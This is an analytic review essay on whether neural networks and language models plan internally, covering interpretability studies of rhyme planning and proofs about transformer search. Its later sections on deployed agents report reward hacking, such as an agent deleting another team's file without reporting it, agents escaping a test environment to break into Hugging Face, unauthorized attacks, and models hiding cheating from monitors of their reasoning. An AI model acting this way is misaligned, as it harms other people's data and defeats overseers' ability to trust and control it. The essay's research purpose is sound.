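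Another commenter questioned the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks at the same time. On this view, the important question is whether some short description generates all the rules. A short description largely generates the rules behind the Sokoban network's planning, but nobody has found one for the Othello network.

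### From small networks to large ones

The Sokoban work shows that training on reward alone can produce internal planning. The conditions were favourable, since mistakes in Sokoban have severe consequences and the network has loops and a memory shaped like the board. Loops may not be necessary, however, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without them. They report similar evidence in a network of the original design that plays a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that transformers may learn a different algorithm.

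These networks are weak evidence about whether large models contain general-purpose search, because each was trained on one narrow task, where a procedure that works for many goals would have helped little. Finding a planner in a large model would also not be enough to predict its behaviour, since Sandmann and colleagues found that a chess network can work out the right move and then play a different one.

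Some findings carry over to larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and all of them learned to represent the board. Their result doesn't show whether the models also compute that representation with a bag of local rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the possibility that a smaller network would have to find a real algorithm, because it would have less room to memorize rules. One commenter was more interested in whether a much larger network would combine its rules into something more unified.

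Researchers are also trying to make the methods easier to reuse. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for planning in trained agents that closely follows the findings of Bush and colleagues. One item is whether the agent revises a plan when its route turns out to be blocked, which researchers could look for in almost any system. Another is whether plans grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which researchers would need to adapt for anything other than Sokoban.

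Language models pose a further difficulty, because their activations aren't laid out like a board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to read a ten-move plan from the activations of a model that navigates grids, before the model starts its written reasoning and again just before its first move. In Sokoban, a probe with 160 adjustable numbers could read the arrow on a square, but the language model study used a small transformer as its decoder, which had to be designed to do as little planning of its own as possible.

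## Experiments on planning inside language models

Researchers can use rhyming poetry to test whether language models plan. The first line of a couplet determines the sound that the second must end on, so a model that plans could choose the last word of the second line before writing the words that lead up to it. This planning would be latent, meaning that it happens in the activations and is not written out in the text.

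### "Rabbit" before the line is written

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise, picking a rhyme only at the end of the line. To check, they trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's computation using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit".

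Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

The researchers could even make the model end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". When they switched on a feature for "green" at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering towards "green" worked only at the newline.

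This is strong evidence that the model can plan the end of a line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their features may not have captured some of the planned words. They also got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose successful cases to report.

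In 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the carrot couplet on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Because the descriptions sometimes contain false claims, the steering is better evidence of a plan than the description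 alone.

### Two conditions for planning

A probe that can predict a later word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but the model doesn't have to plan any of them. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

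1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, and to do so later than the very next word.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", represents "Austin" before writing anything, and then writes "is Austin". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model meets the condition for forward planning. It probably doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because it could write "is" without that representation.

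Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job. All five models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common in English. When it was "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right, and the two smallest always chose "a".

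In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models' errors were therefore not due only to failing to find the answer.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and they activated other features for saying "an". Switching off planning features like these made models worse at the "an" examples they had got right, and making them five times stronger greatly improved performance on the "an" examples they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". The interventions also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these smaller models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When the smaller models failed, far fewer of their planning features were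 active.

The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate steps, rather than directly through a learned association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features while holding all the others fixed, the effect largely disappeared. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left".

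### 985 opening lines

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead, whereas writing a couplet may require planning a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines for the other models to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger models rhymed the second line with the first mostly without an early plan, beginning it with little sign of where it would end. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Features representing that sound then stayed active until the model produced a rhyming word.

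The researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they did plan forward. To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then had the model finish them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered lines to suit that rhyme, they should have been easier to finish with it than the original ones, but they weren't.

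The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. Some features in the 14-billion-parameter model represented a particular upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers switched on features like this in simple children's stories, the models often wrote the word. Only a few outputs also stayed coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, though larger models did this more often. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several words ahead.

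### Planning in small models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report more positive results. They found evidence of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

Their method doesn't require a second network. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 85 lines ending in that sound and averaged the model's activations at the end of each line. To steer a model from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they added

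$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ick}})$$

to its activations at the end of the first line, where $\bar{x}$ is the average for a sound. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the natural one.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely, even without the preceding line. After a first line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish what was left. If the model had chosen the earlier words to fit the rhyme, it should produce a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance. In every model, the intended rhyme came up more often than chance, and when the model had been steered toward a new rhyme while writing the line, the new rhyme was favoured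 to a similar degree.

One reason for caution is that rhyme can correlate with topic. Lines ending in "night" or "light" are often about night or light, so the averaged activations may represent a topic as well as a sound. A model that shifted towards that topic would write lines that suited those words without having planned to use them.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where a probe can decode the rhyme and where the model uses it. They studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

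In one experiment on couplets, researchers trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline, on average eight words or word fragments before the model wrote it. These probes did far better than probes looking equally far ahead in ordinary prose, which did no better than guessing common words. They also did better than probes at the next position, by a margin that grew with the size of the model. In Gemma-3, Google's family of models, the margin rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion.

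Ma and Rui then used activation patching to replace the newline's activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the best patch produced the other rhyme 63% of the time. In early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme instead, but this stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to have an effect. Five attention heads seem to carry most of the information from the last word to the newline.

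No other model in the study used the newline in this way. Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had decodable rhyme information there, but replacing it changed almost nothing. Both models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and may have copied the rhyme to the newline without using it in any later step.

The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) described its findings as a replication of the Claude rhyme-planning result on two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one couplet, inserting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from less than one in ten million to 46%. But the intervention worked only at the final position of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and a revised version of the paper reports that intervening at the newline had no effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the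 model planned the rhyme, because the intervention changed the word only when the model was about to write it.

### What the definitions explain

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest criteria for planning. The model must have a feature that represents a specific future word. Suppressing that feature early must change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and must stop the future word from appearing. Words already in the prompt don't count, since the model might just be copying them.

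By this test, the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B improvised when given the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" began to affect the output only just before the word itself. Features for the rhyme's sound had combined with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab".

The same model sometimes planned when writing computer programs. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in the code. A feature for that 1 was already active just before the model wrote the comma that precedes the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket without writing the rule, so it failed the test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar problems, and even from one word to the next.

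| Study | Models | What counts as planning a couplet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing a planned word at the newline changes the line | Planned words in about half of poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a future word changes the words before it and removes it | Improvisation |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | A line written under steering suits the new rhyme better | Forward planning, little backward planning |
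| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | A line by itself makes its rhyme likelier than chance | Planning in all 23 |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion | Replacing activations at the newline changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Much of the disagreement comes from these choices. A model that represents the need for a word ending in "-ight", but not yet a specific word, can pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Nainani and colleagues'. A model that keeps attending to the last word of the first line also counts as planning for Maar and colleagues if its next line leads towards the rhyme. Ma and Rui look for a separate place where the model has stored the rhyme for later use.

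The tests also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so even a slight tendency towards the rhyme can show up. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finishes each line, which may mask any help from the words already written. Similarly, Maar and colleagues report that steering changed how often every model wrote "a" or "an", whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose the right article unaided.

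Ma and Rui used a single test and found a clear difference between Gemma-3-27B and similarly large models, so differing definitions can't explain all the variation in results. Size alone doesn't determine the mechanism either, even if larger models generally plan more.

### Sums without the usual method

Language models often add numbers without using the general procedure taught in school. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other used a memorized table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

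*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes language models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics" and sorts individual neurons by the rules they follow. For example, one neuron promotes answers such as "5" and "005", and the paper puts it under a rule for results between 4 and 6.

These rules apply more widely than the word "heuristic" may suggest. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the year in an academic citation. The journal's volume number was 36, and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the missing year was 36 + 1959 = 1995. To solve $(4+5)\times 3$, the model used features for $4+5$ to produce an intermediate result instead of an answer. A model can therefore reuse learned rules in unfamiliar settings and combine them into longer calculations. This makes it harder to assume, as Wentworth does, that a large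 collection of rules can't add up to general intelligence. But arithmetic doesn't require choosing between courses of action, so these findings provide little evidence about how far rules could replace planning.

### A map and a route

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and its successors mostly study how models plan the next line of text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests something closer to the planning that risk arguments describe. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, has to move through a grid to reach a goal. The model sees the whole grid as text, reasons in writing, and chooses one move at a time.

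A probe trained on activations from just before the written reasoning identified what was on each square about 70% of the time. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on 15×15 grids. It was worse at finding walls. After the written reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%.

A second decoder tried to read the agent's next ten moves all at once:

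| Moves that had to be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| First seven | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

The written reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read but the map and later moves harder to read. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing an action.

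Random guessing is a weak comparison, however. If the goal is up and to the right, a decoder with only that information could choose randomly between "up" and "right" at each step. On an open grid, it might get five moves correct about 3% of the time and seven about 0.8%. The actual decoder did better than that, but its results are much weaker evidence of a detailed route than the last column suggests.

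The decoded maps might also explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded one, which is consistent with the model planning well from a slightly wrong map. But some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map, and the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did.

The study also doesn't establish that the model uses the map or the route. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the description is much like giving the model a different grid, so it isn't evidence of a stored plan. The study therefore meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

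The model's behaviour suggests a mixture of planning and habit. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the chess network's preference for safe moves, a learned association can keep a model from choosing the best action.

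### From a chosen word to any goal

Choosing a word and then writing towards it is a kind of planning, and in one respect it resembles what Wentworth hopes to find. When researchers switched on "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they changed one component and the rest of the network adapted to the new target. So within couplets, the mechanism can be retargeted for at least a few words. But a model could do this without search if it had learned which phrases usually lead up to which words, just as the 64-entry table on the small grid can serve any goal without computing a route.

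A search would probably involve considering alternatives. Claude 3.5 Haiku did represent both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, but Lindsey and colleagues don't show that it worked out a line for each before choosing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task.

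Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a probe that can tell which path a model chose may identify the other path by elimination, even if the model never considered it. To rule this out, Sion built pairs of problems in which the model's choice and the list of alternatives stayed the same, and only which alternative led somewhere changed. A probe was right 52.1% of the time, which isn't reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored the alternatives, since another probe might have found them.

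General-purpose search would also need to work across very different tasks, and the planning mechanisms found so far look more specialised. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the information about the planned rhyme to later words but contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe models as learning to plan piecemeal, where planning most reduces their training error.

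In July 2026, Anthropic reported a more general mechanism, a set of internal patterns it calls the J-space, which Claude can use for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more demanding cognitive abilities. A shared store like this would be useful to a general planner, since different parts of the network could work on the same goal. But a model could have such a store without a procedure for searching through plans, and recalling facts about France doesn't require one.

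None of these studies shows a language model doing the kind of latent planning that scheming would need. Planning to end a line with "rabbit" doesn't involve reasoning about training or later opportunities, although a capable model could also do that reasoning in writing.

The open models in the couplet studies have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. The strongest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on one couplet. Companies have since released stronger models, which may plan more because of both their size and their training. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict existing text is penalized little for failing to plan, because the text supplies a word such as "an" whether or not the model predicted it. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its own earlier words, so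 its training may reward planning more.

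## Planning in written reasoning and in deployed agents

The most capable systems in use today can spread their planning over many forward passes. Many are reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained, largely by rewarding good answers, to write at length before answering. Such a model can work on one problem for thousands of steps.

Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, describe this kind of problem solving as a cycle of proposing next steps, choosing one, and judging how promising it looks. Their illustration is the game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. Given 2, 7, 8 and 9, a model might write something like this:

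1. 8 × 3 is 24, so try to make 3 from 2, 7 and 9.
2. 9 − 7 is 2. Combining that with the other 2 gives 0, 1 or 4, but not 3.
3. 9 − 2 is 7, and two 7s give 0, 1, 14 or 49. Give up on 8 × 3.
4. 9 + 7 is 16, and 16 + 8 is 24, but that leaves out the 2.
5. Keep the 16. 16 × 2 is 32, and 32 − 8 is 24.

The model is searching here. It tries to make a 3 as a subproblem, drops that after two failures, and then reuses the 16 from another failed attempt. It needed to try only a few of the $36\times18\times6=3{,}888$ ways to carry out the three calculations. The prompt can also retarget this search. If the target had been 40, the same approach would have worked, with 32 + 8 as the last step.

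### Learning to backtrack

A model could also copy phrases like "give up on 8 × 3" from human writing without searching systematically. Several theorists have therefore studied whether a transformer can carry out a real search procedure, one step at a time.

Kim and colleagues hid a branching tree of states from the model. Visiting a state reveals which states come next and gives a rough score for how often random moves from there lead to a reward. The model only has to choose which state to visit next. Kim and colleagues proved that for each of several standard search strategies, including a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, some setting of a transformer's weights reproduces the strategy's choices exactly. The proof is for a simplified transformer, but they also trained ordinary transformers to imitate the strategies approximately.

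Existing language models did worse. On trees with 64 endpoints, 8 of which carried rewards, Qwen3-8B did about as well as a strategy that picks unvisited states at random, and its reasoning version did worse. Extra training on records of searches improved Qwen3-8B significantly. So learning to write long reasoning doesn't automatically make a small model good at search, at least on an abstract tree.

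Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a transformer can learn to search from reward alone. Their agent starts at the top of a hidden tree and can move down to a child node or back up to the parent. It sees only where it is and whether it has hit a dead end, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

The natural method is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last node with an untried option, and continues from there. Suppose the top node leads to A and B, A leads to two dead ends, and the goal is the first node under B. The agent goes to A, tries both dead ends, returns to the top, and goes through B to the goal, taking eight moves in total.

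Two attention heads are enough for this. One looks up which options the agent has already tried at its current node and lowers their scores. The other responds to dead ends by raising the score of "up". Once the agent has tried every child of a node, "up" has the highest score. Yang and colleagues proved that training on trees one level deep, then two levels deep, produces this mechanism, and that it also works on deeper trees.

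They also studied trees where the goal is more likely to be in some places than others. If a node has two children and the goal is the left one 80% of the time, trying the left one first takes one move when the goal is there and three when it isn't, an average of 1.4. Trying the right one first takes an average of 2.6. If rewards are worth less the later they arrive, the agent learns in training to try the more likely branches first.

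Each forward pass in this system applies two simple rules to the record of past moves, and the search happens only across many passes. The mechanism also contains no representation of the goal. In Yang and colleagues' construction, the weights that would respond to the goal are zero, because the episode ends when the agent reaches it. So this transformer takes part in a search without being a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The setting favours search, though, because nothing in the tree shows where the goal is, so the agent can't learn a shortcut that would work better.

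Trees are also easier than most problems because they have no loops. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied networks of one-way links, where a search can go round in circles unless it keeps track of where it has been. They proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search in writing, and that it can learn to do so through gradient training on suitable written examples. For a densely linked network with $N$ nodes, the size of a one-layer transformer (heads × width × numerical precision) would have to grow like $N^2$, compared with $N\log N$ for two layers.

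Adding layers lets a transformer look further ahead before it writes anything. Ma and Sojoudi showed that one with $k\geq3$ layers can check whether the target is within

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 513 for twelve. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer covered about one step per layer, so this is a much more efficient use of depth. But the result is only about what some setting of the weights could do. The proof that training works covers just the two-layer version.

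### Search that developers pay for

Reasoning models seem to weaken the argument that search takes too much computation for training to favour it. Developers now spend heavily on letting models think for longer because this improves the answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, some participants in the LessWrong debate said that these models made the argument look ironic. They added that the models' search would be easy to retarget by changing either the prompt or whatever scores the answers.

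Rohin Shah stood by the cost argument. Shah had always expected that thinking for longer would help, but considered this very different from a network having an explicitly represented goal that engineers could replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would contain such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligence. Shah agreed that changing the prompt would retarget near-future systems, but thought that if this stayed true up to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem and Wentworth's plan would have nothing to solve.

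I think the two sides are mostly talking about different places.

 

Vendrov's argument was about the fixed amount of computation in a single forward pass, which writing more text doesn't increase. But reasoning models do undercut the hope that pressure for efficiency would keep search out of capable systems altogether. Shah's distinction matters because a search in text takes its goal from a prompt people can read, whereas a search in the weights might serve a goal nobody chose.

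### What agents could do by late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks by themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest of these networks. It had stronger security than earlier test networks and, unlike them, no built-in weak path, so a model had to discover a route that the network's designers didn't know about.

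In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI reported in April that the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network had done so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

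The conditions helped the models, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Still, the models kept pursuing one result through many obstacles, which is the kind of competence Soares had in mind. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Forming a hypothesis about a way in and then testing it is search, so these runs do not show dangerous competence without search.

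In November 2026, work with AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted on 21 November the announcement of a proof made via Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Claude can't have memorized the proof, because nobody had one. But we can't tell from a correct proof how many approaches the model tried first, or whether it compared them in its text or in its activations.

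Models have done much worse at inventing ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that improved performance as much as one from a recent human paper they hadn't seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

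This is not directly comparable to the network test, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test too. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior exposure to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluator METR, also reports fast progress in the abilities that AI research needs. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

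Part of the explanation may be that some ideas are easier for a model to check than others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof step, but finding out whether a training method works takes an expensive experiment and some judgement about what the result means. A search procedure can be general and still do badly when it can test only a few candidates. So the failure on Epoch AI's test isn't strong evidence against general-purpose search, though it suggests that today's agents can't yet achieve every goal in a wide class.

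### Reaching the goal the wrong way

Agents also complete tasks in ways that nobody wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

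| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some cheating goes much further than deleting a file. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This resembles step 3 of the argument for catastrophe, since the agents gained unauthorized access to help with their task. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) warns that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked, as one would expect if they were looking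 for whatever works.

A low rate in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Goals that come from the prompt

All these agents have retargetable behaviour. The same model will attack a network, work on a proof or tidy a file store, depending on the prompt. Christiano found this property reassuring. As with the 64-entry table, retargetable behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, and the model might still rely heavily on a compact set of learned rules within each pass.

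Cheating also doesn't establish that a model has a stable goal of its own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

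A stable goal of getting work accepted could explain much of this, since a teammate's success is useful information about what reviewers will accept. But most agents also copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected, which looks more like imitation than a calculation about how to succeed. Agents that pick up methods from each other so easily could still be dangerous, but their behavior gives little support to arguments that require one persistent aim across many situations, such as the argument for scheming.

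### Reading the plan

Where an agent plans greatly affects how easily people can supervise it. If the plan is in its written reasoning, they can search the text for warning signs or have another model check it before the agent acts. To find a plan in the activations, they need methods that researchers have so far used on models writing couplets or playing puzzle games.

Even written reasoning is an incomplete record. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat in the cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of attempts. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written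 reasoning didn't catch every case.

In the missed cases, the model may have planned the cheat in its activations, written something misleading, or cheated out of habit without a plan. These explanations call for different remedies, and the detection rate alone can't distinguish them.

For now, the length of a plan offers some protection against hidden planning. The latent planning found in language models mostly concerns the next few words. Breaking into a computer network takes hours and produces many results that no model could predict in advance, so an agent doing it probably has to write a good deal down. This protection could weaken. Ma and Sojoudi's result means that a deep enough neural network could, in principle, look hundreds of steps ahead and then write only the right moves, without the dead ends that would show a reader what it had considered. Developers could also save money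 by training a model to give immediately the answers that an earlier model reached through long reasoning, much as Leela's network learned from a tree search. This would move some of the planning out of the text.

Supervisors can also watch what an agent does. In one of AISI's tests, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. This set off a security alert and caused no harm. The alert responded to the agent's actions, so it would have worked wherever the model did its planning. It would not have helped against a schemer, which would do nothing an alert could detect until it was too late.
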